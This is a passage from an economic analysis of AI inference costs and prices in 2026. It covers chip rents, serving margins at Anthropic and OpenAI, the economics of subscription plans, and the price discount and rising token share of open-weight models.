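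### Do open-weight prices track cost?

Gundlach's method requires the markup on open-weight models to stay about the same, but not to be zero, because a constant markup doesn't affect how fast prices fall. If hosts charged twice their cost at the start of the 19-month study period and sold at cost by the end, the shrinking markup would account for a 1.55-fold fall in prices each year. The contribution of algorithms would then be 1.9-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

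Markups probably shrank somewhat, because many new hosts entered the market during the study period and new sellers usually push prices down. Using the cheapest host's price reduces this problem, but that host may be slow, run the model at low precision or sell at a loss to win customers. Hosts also charge different prices for the same model, which suggests that some prices aren't cost plus a standard markup.

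Kimi K2.6 provides a rough check because its developer, Moonshot, charged $4 per million output tokens, which Epoch AI guesses was close to cost. The next table divides chip rent by the output that Epoch AI's calibrated model predicts for three request lengths. It assumes a rent of $10 per chip-hour, the low end of what SpaceX charged for small Blackwell clusters in November 2026.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per chip-hour | Cost per million output tokens, full use | Half use |
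|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 million | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 million | $1.67 | $3.33 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 million | $20 | $40 |

The costs include processing the input, for which customers pay separately. At these rents, Moonshot would earn far more than its chip costs on short requests. The margin would be much thinner on 25,000-token requests, which are typical of coding agents, if the chips were busy half the time. The table assumes that the chips process every input from scratch, so prompt caching would lower the cost of long requests.

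The same price can therefore be well above cost for one customer and below it for another. As buyers move to longer requests, a host's costs can rise without any change in its price list. Open-weight prices are still a better guide to cost than closed prices, but the estimate of a 3-fold fall each year is uncertain, and more likely too high than too low.

### More capacity and cheaper capacity

A newer estimate uses chip sales and an index of how well chips perform at inference instead of prices. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

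Most of the 4.6-fold growth came from more computing power, which doesn't make a token cheaper. Only the ratio of the two figures, about 1.8, affects cost. If a unit of computing power cost the same at the start and end of the year, serving an agent's tokens would have become about 43% cheaper.

Faster memory probably explains some of the 1.8-fold gain. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the total memory speed of AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and their arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, a ratio of only 1.2. The estimates cover different sets of chips, but because 1.2 is well below 1.8, serving software could also account for a sizeable part of the gain.

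The 1.8-fold gain should also be smaller than the full effect of algorithms on the cost of a task. It measures how much work the chips can do, so it would miss the savings from a small model matching a larger one's score or from a model reaching an answer in fewer tokens. Gundlach's 3-fold figure includes both.

### What pushed costs up in 2026

Chip rents rose for much of the year because demand grew faster than supply. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about 10-fold a year and capacity to serve a model of fixed size 3.4-fold. It warned that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models, although its demand figures were rough and didn't separate large models from small ones.

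The chip market was already tight in the spring. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of chips to buying drugs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current hourly rate to reserve chips for later, although long contracts usually come at a discount. In late September, the cloud company Nebius announced that it would raise its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% (Scott, 2026).

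Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips then fell 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. New US export controls had left a surplus of chips in the American market, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers had cooled demand. Short-term rents fell less. The hourly rate for Nvidia's B200 dropped 8.8% between November 8 and 24 on the rental platform Ornn. SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

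These swings are large enough to hide or exaggerate progress in software. At Gundlach's rate of 3-fold a year, a 21% rise in rent cancels about two months of gains from algorithms, and a 40% fall has the same effect as five to six months of those gains. Sellers' costs respond later, because a firm that signed a multi-year contract in the summer keeps paying the summer rate.

When chip rents fall, chips may also be in use less of the time. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* described AI startups quietly trying to rent out spare capacity. A startup that uses half its chips and can't rent out the rest pays twice as much per token as one would calculate from the rental rate alone.

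#### Memory, processors and electricity

Agents need more memory than chatbots. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that an agent alternates between calling the model, running tools and waiting. It is useful to keep the conversation's stored results quickly accessible even when the agent is idle, because the next call will reuse them.

In Epoch AI's model, Kimi's stored results take up about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token conversation and about 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token one. After loading the model's weights, the 72-chip rack has room for about 46,000 of the short conversations or 2,900 of the long ones. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) identifies memory capacity as an important bottleneck for agents, and one that standard performance models miss. Servers can move stored results to cheaper, slower memory, but SemiAnalysis notes that they have to do so efficiently.

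Agents also use more CPUs, the ordinary processors that run their tools and coordinate their work. Quartz (2026) reports that data centers built for chatbots had one CPU for every four or eight AI chips, and that AMD, which makes both, sees the ratio for agents moving toward one to one. A forecast based only on AI chip rents will leave out this cost.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a token. If a chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 20 cents an hour, or 7% of a $3 hourly rent. Doubling the price of power would then add about 7% to the cost of a token. Access to power can matter more than its price, because a data center that has reached its power limit can't switch on more chips. For this reason, Artificial Analysis rates hardware by the number of agents it can support per megawatt.

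#### Longer runs

Longer agent runs can outweigh all of these savings because they use more tokens per task. Nvidia, citing OpenRouter's usage data, says a single agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Average prompts have also grown about fourfold. If every token cost the same, switching from chat to agents would cancel more than a year of price cuts at the average rate of 13-fold a year. The actual cost increase is smaller because much of an agent's input is cached, and cached tokens cost less.

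### Which gains can continue

Several techniques can lower costs only once, or only up to a limit.

| Source of the gain | What it changes | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips busy | Share of time in use | At most twofold for a seller at half use |
| Batching | Tokens per second | None once arithmetic is the limit |
| Lower precision | Tokens per second | Up to about twofold for each halving of bits, with few halvings left |
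| Speculative decoding | Tokens per second | 1.6- to 2-fold, mostly taken already |
| Prompt caching | Arithmetic per request | Little for agents that already reuse almost all their input |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Arithmetic per token | Some, but memory limits the benefit |
| Better chips | Cost per unit of work | Continues with each generation |
| Distillation and better training | Size of the model needed | Continues until models become too small for the work |
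| Shorter reasoning | Tokens per task | Continues, but longer agent runs may offset it |

A seller that went from using half its chip capacity to using all of it, halved its models' numerical precision and added speculative decoding could cut its costs as much as 7-fold (2 × 2 × 1.8). That is about a year of decline at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, and the seller couldn't repeat it. The true gain would probably be smaller, because lower precision and speculative decoding relieve the same memory bottleneck.

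One-off gains can still produce a steady trend if engineers keep finding new ones. Epoch AI lists several that came in succession, such as compressing a model's stored results and skipping parts of its computation. It also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Models below some size may be unable to do general agentic work however well developers train them. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so part of the measured fall in prices may not reach buyers.

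A forecaster can estimate each term separately and then combine them. The next table shows this for one year, using invented values for a task of fixed difficulty.

| Term | Cautious case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rent | Up 20% | Down 30% |
| Tokens per second, from better chips, software and smaller models | 1.5 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Share of time in use | Stays at 50% | Rises from 50% to 70% |
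| Tokens per task | 1.5 times as many | Down 30% |
| Cost per task | Up 20% | Down 91%, or 11-fold |

In the cautious case, the cost per token falls 20%, but the longer runs more than cancel the saving. The fast case comes close to the 13-fold average only because all four terms improve at once. Raising the share of time in use to 70% contributes a factor of 1.4, and further increases could give the seller at most another factor of 1.4 in later years.

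## Checking whether today's prices cover costs

Whether prices can keep falling depends partly on whether sellers cover their costs now. If investors are paying part of each customer's bill, prices could rise when the investors stop. The financial evidence seems mixed. OpenAI lost more than $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic, which sells similar models at similar prices, came close to breaking even.

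### Three kinds of below-cost price

Suppose a seller has already rented its chips. Its marginal cost, the cost of serving another million tokens, is $0.10, mostly for electricity. Chip rent, spread over every token sold, adds $0.50 per million, so the average serving cost is $0.60. Training and research add another $0.60, bringing the full cost to $1.20.

| Price per million tokens | Costs it covers | Effect of selling another million | Overall result per million |
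|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | None in full | Loses $0.05 | −$1.15 |
| $0.40 | Marginal cost | Brings in $0.30 towards rent | −$0.80 |
| $0.90 | All serving costs | Brings in $0.80 towards rent and research | −$0.30 |
| $1.50 | Serving, training and research | Brings in $1.40 | +$0.30 |

Only the $0.05 price is a subsidy on each call, because it is the only price at which every extra customer adds to the seller's losses. At $0.40 and $0.90, the seller loses money overall but would lose more by turning customers away.

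The same price can become a subsidy when the chips are full. The seller then has to rent more chips to serve another customer, often at short notice and at a higher rate. If those chips cost $0.70 per million tokens, the marginal cost rises to $0.80, and a seller charging $0.40 loses money on each new call.

Sellers have several reasons to accept thin or negative margins. A low price can win customers who will later find it hard to leave. It can also bring in usage data, and Meta gives customers a steep discount in exchange for theirs. More customers mean larger batches, which lower the cost per token. And a seller with idle chips gains from any price above its marginal cost.

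### Estimating the margin on a call

An outsider can check in three steps whether a price covers costs. GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, is a useful test case because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size or serving cost.

Serving cost can be estimated from chip rent and output per chip. A typical coding-agent request has 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At $10 per chip-hour, with chips busy half the time, serving that request with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 costs about a third of a cent. OpenAI charges 24 cents for it on Astra, or about 7 cents if 90% of the input comes from the cache. Astra would have to be about 20 times as expensive to serve as Kimi before the 7-cent price failed to cover its cost. This threshold is cautious because the Kimi estimate assumes no caching.

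The next step is to compare the price of closed models with what independent hosts charge for open-weight models with similar test scores, which is around 90% less. If the hosts break even and a closed model costs as much to serve as an open-weight one, its developer keeps about 90% of the price after serving costs. If the closed model costs three times as much to serve, the developer keeps about 70%. If the hosts sell at a loss, both figures are too high.

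The last source of evidence is the sellers' own accounts. These average over all customers, so they can show a company-wide subsidy but may not show one that goes to a particular group.

### Anthropic's accounts

The best public evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares on the stock market and updated a week later with third-quarter results. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. That implies a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 85%. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) treats the figure as an answer to people who doubt that AI companies can make money.

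The 85% depends on how Anthropic splits its computing bill between serving and other uses, and outsiders can't check that split. Sacra, a research firm, puts compute and infrastructure expenses at $18.8 billion for the first nine months and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. If the whole $2.4 billion was compute, serving accounted for about 27% of the first-half bill, and the rest went to training, research and other uses.

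Counting all of the compute as a cost of serving customers still gives a minimum margin of 45% for the first half. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) inferred a similar margin of 44% for the second quarter from compute data. So Anthropic's customers as a group paid more than the cost of the chips that served them, whichever split of the compute is right.

The 85% could also overstate what Anthropic keeps. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that over two fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft selling Claude to their cloud customers, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each company. If the three companies kept a fifth of those sales and Anthropic recorded the fee outside its serving costs, the true margin would be about nine points lower. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI developers to report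 token volumes, and revenue and cost per token, much as oil producers report the average price and production cost of a barrel.

Quarterly results can change quickly. The table combines compute figures from Sacra, operating results from Strauss and O'Reilly, and revenue from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
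|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Each extra dollar of revenue came with 32 cents of extra compute in the second quarter and 80 cents in the third. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

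The 80 cents includes compute for training, so serving customers cost less than that. The rise still shows that scarce chips can raise a seller's costs. A company that would comfortably cover its costs on long-term contracts can have a much thinner margin on the last customers it takes on.

Price cuts played a smaller part. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3% to 4% of the revenue Anthropic would otherwise have had, although some cuts came partway through the quarter.

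### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's serving margin is much lower. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $5.7 billion and a cost of revenue, mostly inference, of $3.5 billion, according to figures from The Information cited by 龙 (2026) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. The gross margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier but below the 2025 average of 42% given by 张 (2026) in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*.

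OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research in the same quarter, about four times its gross profit, and its operating loss was $9.3 billion. Even if serving its customers had cost nothing, it would have lost $5.8 billion.

The gap between the 39% and 85% margins may partly reflect different customers. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, while about 80% of Anthropic's came from enterprises that pay by use. The companies may also count the cost of free users differently, so the margins aren't strictly comparable.

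OpenAI's average margin also doesn't show whether each of its models covers its cost. In late July the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. A model with the average margin costs 61 cents to serve for every dollar of sales, so after an 80% price cut it would sell for about a third of its cost. The new price covers Luna's serving costs only if its margin was at least 80% before the cut or OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to run it.

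#### Mistakes in reading these figures

- **Using the net loss.** Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104.0 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar contracts that became more valuable as the company did. Its operating loss was $1.3 billion.

- **Mixing adjusted and unadjusted losses.** OpenAI's operating loss was $12.3 billion in the second quarter on 张's figures, and $10.9 billion in the third according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. That looks like an improvement. The third-quarter figure is an adjusted one, however, and the matching figure for the second quarter is $10.1 billion, so the loss grew.

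- **Confusing net and operating losses.** Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put the 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion, and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) put it at about $21 billion. Spending of $34 billion less revenue of $13 billion gives the smaller number, which is the operating loss. The remainder lies outside operations and is probably mostly non-cash.

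- **Treating revenue per dollar of compute as a gross margin.** Sacra warns against this because the compute figure includes training.

- **Comparing profits before and after a change in contracts.** Anthropic used to record cloud services as an expense as the capacity became available. It has now signed $161 billion in five-year equipment leases, and accountants treat those more like investments, with the cost spread over time.

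### What a subscription costs the seller

Subscriptions are the most likely place to find a real subsidy, because heavy users pay so little per token. By one June 2026 estimate, a $200 monthly plan could yield up to $14,000 of use at metered prices. The seller would lose $13,800 a month on such a customer, as some readers concluded, only if serving the tokens cost as much as the metered price.

Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, $14,000 of metered use costs $2,100 to serve, so a seller charging $200 for it would lose $1,900. The true cost could well be lower, because subscribers pay less than metered rates and Anthropic's revenue is therefore less than the metered value of the tokens it served. The cost would be higher for a seller renting chips at short notice.

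If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of metered use, a $200 monthly plan covers its serving cost until the customer's metered use reaches $1,333 a month. Few subscribers use the maximum, and the lighter users pay for the heavier ones. The example below uses an invented group of 100 subscribers, each paying $200.

| Subscribers | Metered value of each one's use | Cost of serving each | Total cost |
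|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $300 | $45 | $3,150 |
| 25 | $2,000 | $300 | $7,500 |
| 5 | $14,000 | $2,100 | $10,500 |
| All 100 | | | $21,150 |

The plan brings in $20,000 a month and loses $1,150. The five heaviest users account for about half the cost. If they left, the plan would make a monthly profit of $8,350 on the other 95. A seller therefore has good reason to restrict its heaviest subscribers before raising the price for everyone.

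In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover third-party agent tools, so people who wanted to run those tools on its models had to pay for the usage separately. An agent can run day and night, so it can use far more computing than a person typing questions. Anthropic can also design its own coding tool to reuse cached text, but it can't control how other developers design theirs. GitHub announced its switch to token-based limits for Copilot later that month, and the change took effect on June 1.

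Anthropic's subscribers as a group appear to cover their serving costs, judging by the company's accounts. Enterprises paying by use supplied about $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, leaving about $3.2 billion from everything else, presumably mostly subscriptions. Serving all customers cost $2.4 billion, so on those figures subscribers would have covered their costs even if they had used every token.

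The metered price is the right measure of cost only when the chips are full, because a subscriber's agent may then take capacity that a metered customer would have paid for. This may explain why sellers tightened their plans in the spring of 2026, when chips were scarce, without waiting for their serving costs to rise.

### Is cheap AI a temporary subsidy?

People who call cheap AI a subsidy point to the size of AI companies' losses. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter was larger than its revenue of about $10 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*, 2026). These critics argue that prices are low because investors are buying market share, as they once did for ride-hailing apps, and that prices will have to rise.

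The opposing view is that serving is profitable and only research loses money. The evidence favors this for the average call. Both companies have positive gross margins, and Anthropic's revenue exceeded its entire compute bill, including training, in all three quarters of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes further and calls Anthropic profitable, citing operating cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

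Research costs still matter for prices, because a developer that stopped training would soon have an outdated model and lose its pricing power to rivals. Training is therefore a recurring cost of staying in the market, and prices eventually have to cover it.

How much OpenAI would have to change its prices to break even depends mostly on growth. With the same customers and costs, it would have had to more than double its third-quarter prices, and many customers would have left. It could instead break even by growing. If research spending stayed flat, revenue would have to reach about 3.8 times its third-quarter level if each extra dollar of sales brought in 39 cents of gross profit, or about 2.3 times if it brought in 85 cents. Revenue rose almost 50% in that quarter, so neither target is absurd, but research spending is unlikely to stay flat.

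High margins can also push prices down. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, argues that OpenAI will set its prices against Anthropic's now-public margins. A rival that sees an 85% margin knows how far it can undercut the price and still cover its serving costs. This makes a general rise in metered prices less likely than the subsidy view implies. Subscription prices for heavy users are more likely to rise, since a small group of those users probably costs more to serve than it pays.

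### What could end the low prices

*Stock market listings* expose sellers to investors who want profits. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic will prioritize its coding tool's cost efficiency over new capabilities in the near term. But a listing also raises money that sellers can use to keep prices low. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and already had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September.

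OpenAI depends more on new funding. 龙 reports that OpenAI held just over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and expected to use up $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. Without new funding, that money would run out around the end of 2027. The forecast may have improved since. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that by July OpenAI had lowered its projected total cash burn to $278 billion, even as it raised its planned compute spending.

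Debt and fixed commitments could move prices in either direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts Anthropic's committed infrastructure spending at about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, so Anthropic needs to keep growing just to meet the next year's commitments, before it pays its staff. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in contracts detailed in the original filing.

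These obligations won't necessarily push prices up. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has leased its planes. Anthropic contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead and pays whether or not customers use it. An airline with empty seats cuts fares, because an extra passenger costs it very little. If demand for AI grows more slowly than sellers planned, they will probably cut prices towards marginal cost, and those with the largest commitments and the least cash could fail. Buyers would pay very low prices for a while, but might have fewer sellers to choose from afterwards.

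*Scarce chips* have the most immediate effect, because they raise the cost of serving another customer. Anthropic's short-term rentals in the third quarter are an example. Sellers can respond by tightening limits on flat-rate plans, reducing discounts or raising list prices. The events of April 2026 suggest that they tighten limits first. A forecaster watching for the end of a subsidy should track usage limits as well as price lists, since a plan that stays at $200 but allows half as much use costs twice as much per unit of use.

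### Can buyers leave?

A plan to lose money now and profit later works only if customers stay long enough to cover the early losses. Suppose a seller loses $600 winning a customer who later brings in $50 of gross profit a month. If 5% of such customers leave each month, the average one stays 20 months and brings in $1,000. If 10% leave, the average one stays 10 months and brings in $500, so the seller loses $100 per customer.

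Contracts give AI sellers little protection. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, equal to less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

Spending also seems to respond quickly to model quality. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% and OpenAI's grew 18%. In the third, Anthropic's grew 47% and OpenAI's almost 50%. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth to models that were weaker than its rivals', including versions of Claude that users disliked. Growth rates don't measure how many customers switched, and Anthropic still added more revenue in dollars than OpenAI did. But growth rates would be unlikely to change this much in three months if customers were strongly locked in.

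Switching is easiest for a developer who calls a model through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, where changing models can take one line of code. It is harder for a company that has tuned its prompts and agents to one model or put that model through a compliance review. 张 cites Claude Code's strong position in regulated industries such as finance and law, and argues that Microsoft and Google make leaving harder by bundling models with their cloud services. Anthropic's restriction on third-party tools has a similar effect, because subscribers who move to Anthropic's own tools have more to relearn if they leave.

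Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This is strong evidence that they find the product useful, but only weak evidence that they are stuck with it, since they could be spending more with other sellers too.

Companies that buy AI are also worried about its cost. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far," according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A seller that raised prices sharply could lose customers within weeks, while its own compute contracts run for years.

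Anthropic is trying to close that gap by offering enterprises lower token rates in return for non-cancellable, multi-year spending minimums. If such contracts spread, the contracted work it reports in its accounts will grow faster than its revenue, and buyers will have less freedom to leave when the discounts end.

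## Judging how far open-weight models hold prices down

Customers who can leave a closed model need somewhere to go, and the cheapest place is often an open-weight model. Many hosts can sell the same open-weight model, so one that charges far more than its costs gives the others room to undercut it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of serving. That price then limits what the seller of an equally capable closed model can charge:

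highest closed price = open-weight price + the extra that buyers will pay for the closed model

Buyers differ in how much more they would pay for a closed model than for an equally capable open-weight one. Suppose the open-weight model sells for $0.50 per million tokens, and the closed model costs its seller $0.40 per million to serve. A startup would pay $0.10 more per million for the closed model, and a bank that cares about support and legal guarantees would pay $4 more. The startup uses three times as many tokens as the bank.

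| Closed price | Who buys the closed model | Seller's profit per million tokens the bank uses |
|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | The bank | $4.10 |
| $0.60 | Both | $0.80 |

The seller earns more at $4.50. The open-weight model then handles 75% of the tokens, but the closed model still accounts for 75% of the spending. Cutting the price to $0.60 becomes more profitable only when the extra the bank will pay for the closed model falls below 70 cents, which corresponds to a closed price of $1.20. The seller would then halve the price in one step. Open-weight competition can therefore build up for a long time without changing closed prices, and then cause a large cut.

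### How long the cap takes to arrive

Open-weight models limit the price of a closed model only once one of them matches its ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about 4.4 months, using measurements from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, gives an average lag of about four months.

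The lag might be shrinking. In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, and at the fitted rates they would catch up with closed models in about 11 months. On September 1, 2026, they trailed by five points on Epoch AI's index, compared with an average of eight. But the gap tends to widen again with each closed model release, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra later that month.

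Closed developers also replace their flagships faster than open-weight developers match them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. With a four-month lag, Sol and GPT-6 Astra each had a successor before an open-weight equivalent was due. Open-weight models therefore have little direct effect on frontier prices, and more on the prices of mid-tier models and of capabilities that are several months old. For a company that takes three months to review a new model, the lag is effectively three months longer.

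Open-weight models are also less of a bargain near the frontier. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index.

### A 90% discount and a minority of the tokens

The most careful study of the price gap between open and closed models is the December 2025 paper by Demirer and colleagues. They collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and archived copies, and added Microsoft's records of firms' daily use on Azure. Almost all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI, so the comparison of open and closed models relies on OpenRouter.

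They regressed the log of the input price on a benchmark score and an indicator for open-weight models, with controls such as the model's age and developer. Across 152 models, the coefficient on open weights was about −2.0, which means open-weight models were priced 87% lower than closed models with the same score (1 − e^−2). Other versions of the regression gave discounts of 85% to 91%. The 2026 revision in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data and puts the discount at about 90%.

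Prices of open-weight models also changed more often than those of closed models. In a given week, hosts changed 5.5% of open-weight prices and 1.8% of closed prices. Weighted by use, the figures were 10.5% and 0.9%, so the difference was larger among heavily used models.

Hosts competing to serve the same open-weight model charged different prices. For some of these models, the standard deviation of hosts' prices was 1.7 times the mean, while for closed models the ratio was usually close to zero. Faster hosts charged more, but Demirer and colleagues found no significant link between price and the other service qualities they measured. Hosts can also run the same model at different numerical precision or with a lower limit on input length. A closed seller therefore competes with the price of a host the buyer would accept, which may be well above the cheapest listing.

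Despite the discount, open-weight models handled only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed coding model. (The paper's introduction says the share stayed below 30%, which doesn't match the August peak.)

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the low share. Benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or buyers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns and less customer support.

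Small differences in quality can outweigh a large discount when mistakes are expensive. Suppose an open-weight model costs 10 cents per task and succeeds 70% of the time, while a closed model costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. If each failure takes $15 of an employee's time to fix, the expected cost per task is $4.60 with the open-weight model and $2.50 with the closed one. The closed model is the better buy whenever a failure costs more than $4.50. A model with a higher price per token can also be the better buy if it finishes the job in fewer tokens. *Chinese users praise OpenAI’s new GPT-5.6 for efficiency and performance* (Chang, 2026) describes users who liked this closed model even though it cost more than local rivals.

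Trust and data rules matter too. A European company can keep its data out of China by running a Chinese model on a European host, but its lawyers may still object to the model's origin, and the host may not offer the guarantees that a large seller of closed models does.

Habit probably also plays a part. More than half of the firms in the Azure data used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. On OpenRouter, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took tokens mainly from older versions of Sonnet. Customers who choose only among one developer's models aren't treating an open-weight model as a substitute, whatever its benchmark score.

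### Open-weight use in 2026

Open-weight models' share of tokens rose sharply in 2026. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) measured a share of 11% in April and 29% in June on the company's gateway. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives 56% for August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that the share had passed 70%. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of 3.13 quadrillion tokens, shows a similar rise. The last column of the table shows how much more buyers paid per token for closed models, calculated from the token and spending shares.

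| Date | Marketplace | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price per token, as a multiple of open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenRouter | 31% | | |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% | At least 10 |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% | 8 |
| November 2026 | OpenRouter | 73% to 78% | Just over 25% | 8 to 10 |

Buyers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. That is close to the discount in the 2025 study, though the new multiples aren't adjusted for ability. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), a machine-run analysis of 358 OpenRouter list prices, also found no measurable change in the gap since 2023. If the discount barely changed while open models' share more than doubled, the discount alone can't explain the growth.

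OpenRouter credits better open-weight models and the spread of agents. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. In October, the average agent request carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. A customer sending that much text has a stronger reason to look for a cheaper model, and by mid-2026 some open-weight models could do the agents' work.

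This switching lowered the average price even where no seller changed a price. OpenRouter's average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November. If closed tokens always cost ten times as much as open-weight ones, raising the open-weight share from 31% to 78% would cut the average by 59%, which is about half of the fall, measured in logs. The rest came from changes such as caching and lower prices.

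Ramp's figure that 3.6% of businesses on its platform use open-weight or Chinese models can be consistent with these shares, because Ramp counts businesses and the marketplaces count tokens. If four of 100 firms each used 85 times as many tokens as each of the others, those four would account for 78% of the tokens. Ramp may also miss firms that reach open-weight models through a cloud account or another company's software. In June, when 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to open-weight models, about one in eight of its enterprise customers used at least one such model, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

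Switching is easier on OpenRouter and Vercel than elsewhere, so data from those marketplaces overstate how readily the average company would move. But the marketplaces are also a small part of the market. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customized models alone. That is about 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter's entire traffic in late November. Lambert calls all existing measures of open-weight adoption "incredibly imprecise."

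Ramp's 3.6% is the better guide to how many firms have switched for forecasting what a typical business pays, while the marketplace shares are better for forecasting what heavy users of agents will do.

### Did open-weight models cause the price wars?

Price wars have followed several open-weight releases, but sellers usually had other reasons to cut as well.

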